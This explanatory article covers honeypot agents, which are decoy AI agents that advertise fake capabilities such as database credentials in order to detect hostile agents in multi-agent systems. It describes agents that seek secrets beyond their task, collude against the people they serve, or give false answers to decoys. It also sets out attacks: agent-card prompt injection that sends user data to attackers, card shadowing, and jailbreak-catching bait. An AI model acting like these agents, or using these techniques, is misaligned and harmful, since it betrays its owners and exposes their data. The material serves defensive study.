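# Honeypot agents: decoy AI agents in multi-agent systems

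## What is a honeypot agent?

A honeypot agent is a decoy that operates among AI agents. AI agents are programs built around a language model that plan and use tools to reach a goal. The decoy presents itself to the other agents as a useful or privileged peer, but it has no significant power and runs in isolation. It records what the other agents send it and try to do with it. The idea comes from computer security, where defenders have used fake machines and files for decades to detect intruders.

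Suppose a company runs several dozen agents on its network, one of which summarises support tickets. While working through tickets, it looks up the company's other agents and finds one named "vault", described as able to read production secrets on request. The ticket agent asks vault for the password to the customer database. It gets a plausible password that opens nothing, and at the same moment the security team receives an alert with the time, sender and full text of the request. No project depends on vault, and nobody has ever told an agent to use it.

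The case is fictional, but most of its parts exist. Zeltser's *Build a Decoy MCP Server to Catch AI Agent Attackers* gives the code for a fake server called "vault" that advertises one tool for reading production secrets and another for querying a production database. The owner plants the server's address in the configuration file of a developer's AI agent, where an intruder on the machine is likely to look. The first tool returns fake cloud credentials, the second returns a refusal, and each step sends an alert. Zeltser's decoy offers only tools, so it is not yet an agent. Thinkst, a company that sells decoys, offers one that other agents can address as an agent.

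The right conclusion for the security team is less obvious. One of the tickets may have contained hidden instructions, or an intruder may be operating the ticket agent. The agent may also have needed a database lookup to finish a summary and taken the most promising offer it could find. These explanations are hard to tell apart because of a premise that honeypots relied on long before AI agents existed.

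### Honeypots and honeytokens

In *Honeypots*, Spitzner (2003) traces the concept of a honeypot to Cliff Stoll's book *The Cuckoo's Egg* and Bill Cheswick's paper "An Evening with Berferd". Stoll planted files to track a German hacker. In 1991, Cheswick and his colleagues built a walled-off environment and watched an intruder in it for several months. The Honeynet Project, a volunteer research organisation founded in 1999, made such observation a regular practice to learn attackers' tools, tactics and motives and publish the lessons.

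Spitzner defines a honeypot as a resource "whose value lies in unauthorized or illicit use of that resource". It does no productive work and has no authorised users, so in theory it should receive no traffic, and any connection is most likely a probe, an attack or a compromise. The defender therefore does not have to pick hostile events out of a mass of ordinary ones. In Spitzner's example, a honeypot raises ten alerts a day where another system might raise 10,000. He also names two weaknesses: a honeypot detects only activity that reaches it, and an attacker who takes it over can use it to harm other systems.

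The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, instead emphasizes that a honeypot is attractive to intruders, as honey is to bears. When one visits, the visit is suspicious because the honeypot has no legitimate use. Attractiveness and lack of legitimate use are fairly compatible in fake hosts on a company network, because employees seldom connect to unknown machines. But agents often have the job of looking for services that might help them, so an offer that attracts a thief may also attract an honest agent.

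Honeypots differ in their interaction level, which is how much they let a visitor do. Spitzner's example at the low end is Honeyd, a program that watches unused network addresses and answers connection attempts with imitations of real services. When an attacker does something the imitation does not cover, Honeyd can only return an error. A honeynet, at the high end, is a whole network of real computers running real applications, behind a gateway that lets traffic in and controls what goes out. The defender learns far more from a honeynet but takes a larger risk, since the attacker has working machines to misuse.

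A decoy does not have to be a machine. In February 2003 Augusto Paes de Barros suggested on a security mailing list that fake accounts and documents could also serve as decoys, and called them honeytokens. An article that Symantec (2003) published later that year gives what became the standard example, in which a hospital adds a bogus patient record under the name John F. Kennedy to its database. No such patient exists, so an employee who opens the record is probably snooping. However, the article warns that someone who opens a honeytoken may be a confused employee looking in the wrong place, and that the defender will need other means to establish intent.

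Researchers have applied the premise to AI agents more readily than they have tested it. *Optional Traps* (2026), an experimental study of agents that encounter fake credentials, notes that earlier work argues that deception should catch such agents, but that few studies compare a system that uses deception with an equally hardened one without it.

### Agents that find and call one another

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "multi-agent system" for any group of two or more AI agents that make their own decisions, may hold private information, and interact through direct messages or by changing a shared environment. The agents may have one owner or many. A small example is the assistant at Eon, a cloud data company, described in *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (Schifter, 2026). It answers employees' questions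 through several specialist agents, three of which had to move into separate services.

The three now communicate through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that began at Google and lets an agent find other agents and hand tasks to them. Chikura (2026), writing for a vendor of monitoring software, describes it as a stable open standard under the Linux Foundation. According to *Vibe Coding A2A*, a set of workshop slides by Zahid and Linn (2026), agents use A2A to communicate with each other, while a model uses a related standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), to communicate with its tools. Zeltser's fake vault uses MCP, but a honeypot agent would normally use A2A or a similar protocol.

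Each A2A agent publishes an agent card, a machine-readable file that gives its name, skills, address and access requirements. Other agents read the card when they decide where to send a task, but the protocol does not verify that the card is true. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, 2026) points out that authentication establishes who returned a result but not whether that participant has authority over the matter, and that a valid card may overstate what a service can do. Both attackers and defenders can exploit this gap. A honeypot agent is essentially a well-formed card that a defender publishes with nothing of value behind it.

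An attacker can also use a card for prompt injection, which means placing text in what an agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. Semiconductor Engineering's *Agent Card Poisoning* describes systems that paste a card's text into the model's context. The model may then treat a description as a command and send a user's data to an address that the attacker controls. An agent that its owner built and configured correctly can therefore act for an attacker without a stolen password or any change to its code.

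### Four properties

The term has no settled definition, but four properties mark the thing off from its neighbours. A honeypot agent is a decoy in the form of an agent that:

1. advertises a capability which other agents might want;
2. has no consequential power;
3. runs in isolation from real systems;
4. logs every contact, meaning every message, task or request that another agent sends it.

Nothing in this list requires the decoy to contain a language model. It counts as an agent here because other agents can find it and address it as one, and fixed replies may be enough for that.

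A decoy agent must advertise itself to be found by agents that choose their peers by reading cards. An agent that scans the network would find even a silent decoy, just as attackers who scan whole ranges of addresses find Honeyd's decoys at unused ones. Wording also matters, and Zeltser advises naming fake tools after plausible internal services, since a generic name such as "query" looks like bait.

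If the decoy has real power, the defender has built a privileged agent and invited attackers to it. A decoy that does useful work will also acquire legitimate users, whose requests will look much like an attacker's, so the defender can no longer treat any contact with it as suspicious. Less obviously, a decoy can have power simply because other agents believe it. Liu and colleagues give the example of a coordinating agent that asks a payment service whether a batch of payments has approval and passes the answer on to the agent that submits them. A decoy replacing that payment service could do damage with a single false "yes", even with no access to any account.

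A decoy's false answer can spread to other agents and do harm, whatever the motive behind it. Liu and colleagues ran 975 matched pairs of tasks, one version malicious and one benign, in which a participant with ordinary privileges altered something it was entitled to publish or return. The alteration often took hold at the first step in 90% or more of cases, and the share of these local successes that went on to affect the task itself ranged from 7.1% to 100%. The experiments tested malicious participants, not decoys, so the figures don't estimate the harm a honeypot agent would do, but the same mechanism applies. "No consequential power" therefore has to cover what the decoy tells its peers as well as what it can operate.

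Isolation guards against takeover, the second of Spitzner's weaknesses. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) protected web applications with lures and sent every client that took one to a separate copy of the application, with its own network, storage and fake secret. In about half of the runs in which ARTEX, an open-source attack framework built on AI agents, faced these defences, its exploit worked on the copy and left the real application intact. If the copy had shared storage or credentials with the original, the defence would have led the attacker to them. This evidence comes from web servers, but the case for isolation is, if anything, stronger for a honeypot agent that uses a language model, because it reads visitors' messages and is therefore vulnerable to prompt injection.

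Finally, a decoy needs to log visits. Without a log, it may waste a visitor's time, but nobody learns of the visit. Even a simple log can distinguish between kinds of interest. Zeltser's server raises one alert when a visitor reads the list of tools and another when it calls one, and the second alert includes what the visitor asked for. A honeypot agent may record more, since agents commonly explain in sentences what they want and why, though the explanation may not be true. Schifter reports that the A2A protocol does not carry the identity of the person an agent is acting for. On a network like Eon's, a honeypot agent's log would therefore identify the agent that called but might not show who, if anyone, had sent it.

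### Other things called honeypots

Much of the literature on honeypots and AI agents is not about honeypot agents, and results from one kind of decoy do not necessarily apply to another.

Among other things called honeypots, the most common is a decoy server for attacking AI agents. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) dates this idea to late 2024, when two groups arrived at it independently. Reworr and Volkov's *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) describes a server, exposed to the internet, with prompt injections meant to make an AI attacker reveal itself. Pasquini and colleagues used injections to make the attacker sabotage its own work. Roh and colleagues tested similar servers and measured a large effect. With lures and rerouting in place, Claude Opus 4.8 compromised the real application on 5 of 40 tasks, compared with 26 of 40 without them. But every attacker in that experiment had orders to attack and a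 target to break into, whereas a honeypot agent offers cooperation to agents whose orders its owner may not know. Experiments with decoy servers can show that AI attackers take bait, but they provide much less evidence about which agents will approach a decoy peer or how many of them will be innocent.

The name also refers to a language model that runs a classic honeypot. The model imitates a Linux machine, for example, and makes up the output of each command an intruder types. In *SoK*, a review of this work, Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) explain that a model might give a cheap and safe low-interaction decoy the realism of a real system, but they find only incremental progress in actual deployments. The expected intruders have mostly been scripts or people, although Bridges and colleagues argue that AI agents would be more suitable opponents. A honeypot meant for AI agents would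 be closer to a decoy agent in a multi-agent system, but still different, because the visiting agent would be logging in to a fake computer rather than dealing with a peer.

Safety researchers also use "honeypot" for a test scenario that tempts a model to misbehave. The testers might leave a password within reach, forbid its use, and give the impression that no one is watching. Because they choose the model, write its instructions and can repeat the run as often as they like, they can measure how that model tends to behave. The owner of a honeypot agent has none of this control. The decoy operates in a running system, and each contact is an incident to investigate. The owner often doesn't know what instructions the other side was given.

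### Which agents might make contact

Defenders usually expect the visitor to be an agent sent by an outside attacker. Such agents are already in use. Roh and colleagues report that ARTEX appeared in July 2026 and that both financially motivated and espionage groups were using it by late August. These agents search a network for anything that will help them get further, and a peer that offers secrets is an obvious target.

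A compromised insider is a legitimate agent whose behaviour an attacker has changed, for instance by prompt injection through a document, web page or tool output. Its identity, permissions and job are real, so almost all of its requests may look normal. A decoy can help reveal the compromise because the attacker's goal may lead the agent to interact with the decoy when its job gives it no reason to.

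Other agents go astray with no attacker involved. Thinkst's documentation mentions the possibility of agents being released on a network unintentionally. *Honeypots for AI Agents*, by an engineer who writes as obormot, notes that agents often run with access to credentials, configuration files and command histories, and that nothing stops a misbehaving agent from reading them. An agent told to repair a failed software build might decide that it needs an administrator's password and look for one. An investigator who traced that request back would find no intruder, because the agent had adopted a goal that nobody set. Agents may also collude against the people they serve, and Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that each agent's actions can look harmless on their own.

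Some visitors will be honest agents that came by mistake. With Zeltser's decoy, the developer's own agent reads the same configuration file as the intruder, so it will connect to the fake server and set off the alarm at the start of every session unless the developer tells it to skip that server. Tracebit's *Detecting a rogue AI agent or MCP client* (2026), a vendor's guide, advises owners to treat any interaction with a decoy as unauthorised by definition. That is reasonable for a credential hidden where no agent has a reason to look. It is harder to defend for a decoy that publishes a card inviting agents to connect, because an agent that needs a secret for its work and accepts an offer to supply one may have done exactly what its owner wanted.

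## How does a honeypot agent get other agents to contact it?

A honeypot agent does no real work, so no other agent needs to call it. Other agents contact it only if they can find it and it offers something they are looking for. On a network that uses A2A, they find it and learn what it offers mainly through its agent card, which is handled like any other agent's card.

### From card to contact

*We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) divides discovery into steps. A user gives an agent a task and the addresses of one or more possible helpers. The agent, acting as the client, fetches each helper's card and puts the card's free text into its language model's context. The model compares the skills on the card with the task and decides whether to call the helper. No person has to review the card.

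The ticket agent would find vault's card in this way and send vault a message asking for a database password. Under A2A, vault can answer at once or open a task that the ticket agent can follow until it ends. Either way, the decoy can log the message. This will be the first entry in the log unless the ticket agent fetched the card from vault's own server, in which case the log will show that request first.

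A card's wording can influence only clients that read cards to choose their peers. Ghumare (2026) points out in the developer guide *A2A v1.0* that an A2A skill has a name, tags and examples but no formal meaning. A client must therefore either ask a model to match the task to an agent or follow a routing table. A model may pick vault because of its description, but a client that follows a routing table will not contact vault unless someone adds it to the table.

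Whether other agents contact a decoy also depends on when they discover it. *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a draft from the IETF, the internet's main standards body, distinguishes between discovery before a task, for instance from a local file, and discovery during a task, when an agent queries a source for something it needs. If every agent in a system has a fixed list of peers, honest agents are unlikely to meet a new decoy, so any contact with it is more suspicious.

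Honest agents do sometimes respond to cards. In *An Agent Found Me*, Bob (2026), an AI agent with its own blog, describes how an agent from a project called AI Village read Bob's card and then opened an issue on GitHub, a contact channel the card listed. AI Village was systematically approaching other agents at the time and made ten attempts in one session. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests that a decoy's owner should watch every address on the card, not just the A2A one.

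### A decoy card

Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for version 1 of the protocol, lists eight required fields for a card. A card for vault can make do with those:

```json
{
  "name": "vault",
  "description": "Issues read-only credentials for production databases.",
  "version": "1.4.2",
  "supportedInterfaces": [{
    "url": "ADDRESS-OF-THE-ISOLATED-DECOY",
    "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
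    "protocolVersion": "1.0"
  }],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": false, "pushNotifications": false },
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "skills": [{
    "id": "issue_db_credential",
    "name": "Issue database credential",
    "description": "Returns a read-only credential for a named database.",
    "tags": ["secrets", "database"],
    "examples": ["Credential for the customer database, ticket 4471"]
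  }]
}
```

The name and description are the main bait, and they are deliberately dull. Describing vault as the best or preferred source of credentials might bring it more contacts, but many of the extra visitors would be honest agents following the recommendation. It could also make the card look malicious. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues found a real card for a cryptocurrency agent called Einstein, with the claim that Einstein "should be the top recommendation" in its description. The language models they used to judge cards classed it as malicious.

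The version number is a required field, and it should look like it came from ordinary maintenance. The fake server in *Build a Decoy MCP Server to Catch AI Agent Attackers* reports version 1.4.2 followed by what looks like a build code.

The interface entry contains the decoy's address and the form of A2A it uses. JSON-RPC is a sensible choice because it has the widest client support, according to Ghumare. Older clients may get an error from a server that offers only version 1.0, because the server must treat any request without a protocol version as version 0.3. Ghumare solves this by listing a second interface for 0.3, and a decoy that should be open to older agents needs one too.

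Both optional capabilities, streaming and push notifications, are off. Streaming would give the defender more behaviour to imitate. Push notifications are riskier because they would make the decoy send messages to an address that the visitor supplies. The input and output fields specify plain text, which keeps the program simple and encourages visitors to write in sentences.

A client's model compares its task with the skill entry, and Ghumare likens the examples in that entry to product copy. Vault's example includes a database and a ticket number. A client that imitates it will supply both, so an investigator can check whether the ticket exists and whether it related to that database.

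The card leaves out the optional security fields, so any agent can call vault without logging in. A company could instead require its normal login, which would log each caller's verified identity but keep out intruders without an account. Either way, the card itself should be readable without a login, because new clients need to fetch it to discover the agent.

A card filter may flag this bait. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built one that adds points for warning signs, such as references to credential access and private network addresses. A card with three points counts as suspicious and one with eight as malicious. If vault ran on an internal network, its card would probably get points for both signs. A genuine secrets service's card would too, so the score does not expose the decoy. But a company that quarantines suspicious cards would have to exempt vault or accept that some of its agents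 will never see it.

### Why clients believe the card

A client usually knows little about a remote agent beyond its card. *Card Signing*, from the documentation of the agent-building framework AG2, calls the card the client's only source of truth. A2A lets the issuer sign a card and the client verify the signature, though AG2 makes both steps optional. A valid signature ties the card to a key and shows that nobody has altered the card since it was signed. The owner of vault could sign vault's card with the company's real key, and every check would succeed even though the skill on the card does not exist.

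The client can't inspect the agent behind the card to check what it can do, either. *A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) explains that A2A agents work together without showing each other their internal logic, memory or tools, which makes it hard to verify their abilities independently. A client that wants to know whether vault can issue credentials has little choice but to request one from it, and so contacts the decoy.

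Malicious cards exploit the same weakness. Li and colleagues define an attack called capability cloaking, in which an agent has abilities that its card omits:

actual abilities ∖ declared abilities ≠ ∅

The backslash means "without", so the formula states that something remains when the declared abilities are taken away from the actual ones. A honeypot agent has the opposite mismatch, since its card declares an ability that the program lacks:

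declared abilities ∖ actual abilities ≠ ∅

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues would class this as skill deception, one of ten attacks in their taxonomy. Their best judge caught 97.0% of 600 attacks inserted into real cards and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the 60 untouched originals. Those results don't show that a judge would recognise vault, because a plausible lie in ordinary wording contains little suspicious or inconsistent text to detect. An attacker who writes an equally plain card gets the same advantage as the decoy.

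The main drawback of advertising a decoy through a card is that the decoy works best on agents that are also easy to deceive. If a company encourages its agents to trust whatever they find in the directory, more of them will contact vault, but real attacks will also become easier. Ghumare advises clients to verify the signature and then decide separately whether to delegate work to the organisation behind it. A company that follows this advice can leave vault off its list of approved peers. Its honest agents should then stay away from vault, while an intruder's agent has no reason to respect the list.

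This works less well if the network enforces the list. A compromised agent that tried to call vault would never reach it, so the owner would need a record of blocked attempts as well as the decoy's log.

A decoy should also not imitate a real service. Ghumare describes an attack called shadowing, in which a card copies a trusted one and changes only the address. A decoy built this way would draw real tasks away from the real agent. Vault should offer something that no real service on the network offers, or at least offer it under a clearly different name.

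### What to offer

Vault offers privileged access. A decoy could instead offer scarce data, or help with a task that an honest agent should not have. The comparison of these three baits below is based on reasoning about what different agents are likely to seek, not on an experiment.

| Bait | Example | Likely visitors | Honest agents also drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged access | Credentials for a production database | Intruders trying to get further, compromised agents, agents that lack a permission | Some, mostly agents stuck on a task |
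| Scarce data | A complete customer list | Data thieves, compromised agents with orders to leak | Many, because looking things up is ordinary work |
| Help with a suspicious task | Deleting audit records | Agents that already have such a goal, agents looking for accomplices | Few, unless the offer is vague |

The number of honest agents that contact vault depends heavily on how a company issues credentials. If each agent receives its credentials in advance, none should be looking for more, so a request to vault is odd. If agents routinely ask other services for short-lived credentials, vault looks like one more such service.

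When a honeypot agent offers scarce data, its owner can reduce mistaken visits by choosing data that few jobs require. Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) gives the example of network diagrams on a backup server, which appeal to an attacker who wants to learn about the infrastructure. An agent that answers support tickets has little use for them, but one that maintains the network might need them.

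Offering help with a suspicious task seems to be the best way to separate hostile agents from honest ones, but a wary attacker may recognise the decoy, because few companies would run a service that deletes audit records on request. The offer could also suggest the idea to an agent that had not considered it, which would make the defender partly responsible for the contact.

Thinkst sells a milder version called Agent Provocateur, a web service that offers to help any agent that finds it with whatever that agent is trying to do. The company reports that attacking agents interacted with it "100% of the time" on its internal test networks, across many open and frontier models. This is the vendor's own figure, and it covers only agents deployed to attack. It does not show how many honest agents would accept the offer, which is general enough to suit their tasks too.

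### Where to put it

Any agent on the internet can read a public card, but few may be looking for one. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million domains for cards at the standard location and found 310 valid ones, or about one per 116,000 domains. A2A has no standard registry that lists these cards. A public decoy would also log visits from surveys like theirs, which read cards without trying to use the agents. It might help its owner study outside agents, but it would reveal little about the owner's own agents.

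An internal directory puts the decoy where those agents look for help, so it is the natural place to catch compromised insiders, but also where honest agents are most likely to call by mistake. A2A Project's *Agent Discovery in A2A* notes that a registry can protect sensitive details by returning different cards to clients depending on their identity and permissions. A defender could use the same feature to hide vault from agents whose jobs involve fetching secrets. Contact from any other agent would then be harder to explain innocently, but vault would be less likely to catch a compromised agent that can't see it.

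A decoy entry in an agent's MCP configuration covers only one machine. In Zeltser's design, a fake entry named vault sits beside a real one for GitHub. The developer can add vault to the list of disabled servers in the settings of Claude Code, a coding agent, so that their own agent doesn't set off the alarm. An intruder who checks the settings may notice that vault is disabled, but people disable real servers too.

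Decoys can also be placed among the tools that an agent uses for its job. In *Securing AI Agents with Honeypots*, Beelzebub, the developer of an open-source honeypot, adds fake functions to these tools to catch an agent that an attacker has manipulated through prompt injection. Zeltser's decoy, by contrast, is meant for an intruder who reads the agent's files. One fake function is described as able to view user accounts, reset passwords and deactivate accounts, and another as able to search system logs. Both are described as requiring administrator privileges.

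Beelzebub claims that these fake functions produce few false positives because no agent should ever have a legitimate reason to call them, but it offers no measurements. The examples raise some doubt, because the fake functions partly duplicate the real tools, which include one that retrieves user information and one that searches audit logs. An honest agent that needs a user's details could call a fake function by mistake.

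An agent would probably call a decoy function more often than contact a decoy agent, because it can consider its tools at every step but looks for peers only when it has a task to delegate. Even good measurements of decoy functions would therefore not apply directly to decoy agents.

A breadcrumb is a note or file on a real system that points its reader to a decoy. Breadcrumbs reach agents that read files without consulting a directory. Thinkst's version is an onboarding document for agents that directs them to a decoy help service. The company suggests leaving it in a folder that appears to belong to a security program, among other onboarding documents on a file share, or in a fake code repository as a SKILL.md file, a type of file that coding agents check for instructions. The breadcrumb works only if the machine that holds it can connect to the decoy.

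A breadcrumb works much like a prompt injection, and its wording affects who comes. If the note instructs every agent to enrol before starting work, an honest but obedient agent may enrol. A note that only describes the service lets the agent decide whether it wants what the service offers. Location also affects who comes, because honest agents have no work to do in a fake repository but may read a busy file share every day.

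### How many decoys

A simple formula gives a first estimate of how many decoys a system needs. Suppose that D of its N agents are decoys and that an attacker contacts k different agents at random. There are C(N, k) ways to choose k agents from N, and C(N − D, k) of these avoid every decoy. The probability that the attacker contacts at least one decoy is:

P = 1 − C(N − D, k) / C(N, k)

If five of 100 agents are decoys, an attacker that contacts ten agents at random has about a 42% chance of meeting a decoy. With 30 contacts, the chance is about 84%. Doubling the decoys to ten raises the chance for ten contacts to about 67%. Tracebit, which sells decoys, claims that AI attackers search broadly and are more likely than a cautious human to touch one. If so, attackers will often contact many agents, and a handful of decoys may be enough.

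But few attackers would choose at random, and targeted choice can raise or lower the chance of meeting a decoy. Suppose that eight of the 100 agents advertise access to secrets, including all five decoys, and that the attacker contacts two of the eight. Its chance of meeting a decoy is 1 − C(3, 2)/C(8, 2), or about 89%, compared with about 10% if it had picked two agents from the whole system. If the attacker wants only the payment agent and already has its address, the chance is zero however many decoys there are. The chance is also zero if the attacker recognises and avoids the decoys. N and D should therefore count only the agents that the attacker would consider contacting.

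An honest agent that needs a secret and picks at random from those eight also has a five in eight chance of choosing a decoy on its first attempt. Adding more decoys of the same kind would catch more attackers but also more honest agents, unless the owner keeps honest agents away from the decoys.

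## How much should a honeypot agent be able to do?

If vault answers another agent with only an error message, the contact still triggers an alert, but the log contains one request and little to explain it. If vault can hold a conversation, the visitor may say which tables it wants, where it will send them and who gave it the job. But the abilities vault needs to hold a conversation also give a hostile visitor more to take over, and they make it harder for the owner to predict what vault will tell the next honest agent.

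Tests of decoy servers suggest that extra freedom may help a honeypot agent hold an attacker's attention. In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six common kinds of fixed decoy, such as misleading files, on attacking agents built on six language models. On average, the decoys influenced less than a fifth of the agents' first 20 steps. The researchers think capable agents notice inconsistencies in material that never changes and go back to the real target. But a honeypot agent can raise an alert without holding a visitor's attention, because the first message it receives triggers the alert. Further abilities are worth their risk only if the owner will use what the visitor reveals later.

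### Autonomy and power

An agent's "freedom" can mean its autonomy or its agency. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. Its five levels are named for the user's role, from operator, who directs everything the agent does, through collaborator, consultant and approver, to observer, who can only watch. The paper treats agency, the capacity to carry out intentions, as a separate property that depends on the agent's tools. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy and low agency.

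A honeypot agent should be like the calculator agent. Contacts may come at any hour, and a visitor is unlikely to wait while somebody approves each reply, so vault has to answer on its own. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. Under that rule, a decoy script that answers everyone with the same sentence would get the strictest controls, even though a decoy's risk depends much more on its agency than on its level.

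The levels also fit honeypots badly because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which in vault's case is the visitor. An agent at the lowest level follows its user's directions, so at that level vault would take orders from the agent it is supposed to watch.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has a scale that covers power in more detail. At its level A1, an agent may analyse, explain, recommend and propose actions, but cannot itself cause a consequential effect. Vault needs slightly less power than this. It should be able to ask and acknowledge, but not recommend, because a recommendation from a service that other agents trust can have consequences. In the earlier example, a payment service's false "yes" releases a batch of payments.

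### Scripted replies

The simplest decoy matches each request to a reply that its owner wrote in advance and keeps no memory of earlier requests. The fake server in *Build a Decoy MCP Server to Catch AI Agent Attackers* works this way. Its refusals all read "Access denied. Incident logged.", which an attacker should take for a real security control. Because the program only selects a reply, it cannot approve a payment or reveal a customer's name unless its owner wrote a reply that does so.

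A prompt injection sent to such a decoy has no model to act on, but its text still goes into the alert. Zeltser advises owners to sanitise the text before passing it to a chat channel or a monitoring system. If the security team uses an AI agent to sort its alerts, that agent will read the injection and may follow it.

Thinkst released two decoys in September 2026 that show how far this design can go. One is Agent Provocateur, the web service that offers to help agents with their objectives. According to Thinkst, it is a web page that describes itself and directs agents to an interface for dealing with supposed subagents, such as an environmental support agent and a result validator. These subagents ask the visitor about its task, its identity and the environment it runs in, but give no help. Their questions can become more pointed, such as which systems the agent plans to act against next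 or which username its process runs under.

Agent Provocateur sends canned replies and doesn't use a language model. Thinkst describes it as a stateless service that pretends to have a model behind it, and says it gives enough feedback to keep an attacker interested. This is plausible, because the visiting agent has its own model and can interpret each reply in light of its goal.

The other decoy asks for the same kinds of information over A2A, so it is a closer match for vault. An alert from Agent Provocateur contains the visitor's answers, including its stated identity and goal. Thinkst says an alert from the A2A version contains the data from every call.

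Thinkst's announcement claims 100% for Agent Provocateur but gives no comparable figure for the A2A decoy. It leaves out the number of runs and defers a description of the test range to a later post. Without that description, the 100% figure is hard to interpret, because an agent could hardly miss the decoy on a small range with few other services. The figure counts agents that interacted with the decoy, whether or not they answered truthfully. In one of Thinkst's examples, the visitor supplied an SSH key that did not exist.

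Thinkst warns that attackers could learn to recognise both decoys, because neither imitates an existing service. It advises customers to run them on separate devices, away from decoys that mimic real servers. Fixed wording probably makes them easier to recognise, since an attacker who has seen one copy can search for the same sentences elsewhere. A company can avoid the fixed wording by writing its own questions for vault.

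SecurityInfoWatch reports that Acalvio, another decoy vendor, has announced a product called Deception Guardrails, which includes decoy AI agents, decoy MCP servers and fake document stores for models to search. Acalvio claims that the product will detect compromised agents before they reach real assets and will feed attackers fabricated data. SecurityInfoWatch gives no measurements and does not say whether scripts or models produce the decoy agents' replies.

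### A model that can only write text

A language model can answer unforeseen requests and refer back to what the visitor said earlier. In this design, it may decide how to phrase a reply and what to ask next. It must never call a tool, contact another agent first, or tell a visitor that anything is approved. It should hold no real secrets or company data, because a visitor may get it to repeat whatever it has. The program around the model has to enforce these limits, since a prompt injection can override instructions in the prompt.

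The best measurements of model-driven decoys come from fake web applications. In *Honeyval*, Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues (2026) had five inexpensive models imitate 16 applications, including a forum, a shopping cart and a store for secrets. They gave each of four attacking agents a specific goal, such as deleting a database table, and allowed it to leave if it suspected a honeypot. The decoy models had no access to real system resources, so no attack could succeed. For comparison, the researchers also wrote a simple rule-based decoy for each application.

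The attackers sent an average of 78.5 requests to the model-driven decoys and 30.7 to the rule-based ones. They identified the model-driven decoys as honeypots in about 24% of runs and the rule-based ones far more often, but one attacker's verdicts were unreliable because it also flagged about a quarter of the real applications. On average, an attacker spent 3.5 times as much on its model as the decoy did. The ratio varied a good deal, and a decoy running on Claude Haiku 4.5 cost about 3.5 times as much as an attacker running on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash.

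Using a model did not by itself make a decoy convincing. Vero and colleagues also tested Trapster, an existing honeypot whose model sees only the address of each web request, and one of the attackers recognised it in 99% of runs. In another test, they left out the earlier conversation whenever a second model judged that a request didn't need it, and detection rose from 38% to 66%. The attackers' stated reason was often that a reply contradicted an earlier one, so a decoy that talks freely needs a reliable memory.

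They also cited slow responses, with median delays ranging from 3.3 to 13.7 seconds. Such delays are strange for a web server but normal for an agent that calls a language model. Vault could probably take that long without raising suspicion, and an instant answer to a complicated question might look more suspicious. Honeyval's other results apply less readily to decoy agents, because its attackers had a full specification of each application to check the replies against and were all told to attack. Nobody has run a comparable test with decoy agents and both honest and hostile peers.

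If an injection succeeds against a text-only vault, the visitor controls what vault writes. The visitor may obtain vault's instructions and learn that it is talking to a decoy. It could also make vault write that a payment has been approved, then show that message to a third agent as a statement from a privileged service. Vault should keep a separate memory for each visitor, or one visitor's injection could affect its replies to the next.

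A visitor can also run up the bill for a honeypot agent's model by sending many messages or long ones. Bridges and colleagues cite evidence from deployed honeypots that ordinary attack traffic already exceeds the rate limits of commercial model services. An internal decoy agent should get far fewer messages, but it still needs a limit on their number and length.

The owner can reduce the danger from an injection by having the model choose from a list of prewritten replies instead of composing its own. The program would accept only a number from the model and send the corresponding text. A successful injection could then at most make vault send the wrong question. Vault would sound stiffer and could not respond to every detail, but many real services sound like that.

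### Bait that nobody can use

Whoever writes a honeypot's replies needs a rule for what to include. Wu, Wang and Liao (2025) propose one for chatbots in *Active Honeypot Guardrail System*. Their system defends against multi-turn jailbreaks, in which a user leads a model to forbidden content over several harmless-looking messages. A separate model adds bait questions to the chatbot's safe answers, in the hope that a malicious user will answer them and reveal more about their goal. The bait must be "relevant yet non-executable", meaning close to what the user asked about but without steps, quantities, tools or sources that would help anyone do harm.

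Wu and colleagues score bait on two scales from 0 to 1. On the attractiveness scale A, oddly, 0 means that the user clearly followed the bait and 1 that the user ignored or distrusted it. On the feasibility scale F, 0 means purely general content and 1 means a usable recipe. Low values are therefore good on both. They combine the two in a harmonic mean:

HUS = 2AF / (A + F)

The reported averages, A = 0.0818 and F = 0.0750, give a combined score of about 0.078. But a harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two values, so bait with a complete recipe (F = 1) that nearly every attacker followed (A = 0.05) would score about 0.095, which is hardly worse. An owner who adopts the rule should check the harmfulness of replies separately, so that attractiveness can't make up for it.

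The test was preliminary. The system stopped 98.05% of attacks on GPT-4o, while the model's own defences stopped 19.96%. But the data contained no harmless conversations, so a system that blocked everybody would have scored 100%.

The rule is still useful for a honeypot agent if "executable" is read more broadly. Nothing in Vault's replies should lead a peer to cause harm, even an honest one that believes every word. "Your request has a reference number" passes this test, but "payment batch 12 has approval" does not. A fake password passes only if it isn't paired with a real account name, because an honest agent might try it several times and lock a colleague out. Acalvio's fabricated data would need similar care, since an honest agent could copy it into a report.

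### A model with simulated tools

In the most capable design, vault appears to carry out actions, such as opening a database session, listing tables and returning rows, but all of it is invented. The model is allowed to decide what the visitor finds. It must never reach a real tool or network, and it should not have final control over what the simulation records as fact.

AgentSnare shows how to divide the work. Wang and colleagues built it to divert attacks on web applications. When an attacker opens a file that does not exist yet, a model proposes its contents:

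(reply, new facts) = M(history, request, recorded facts, permitted next items, server profile)

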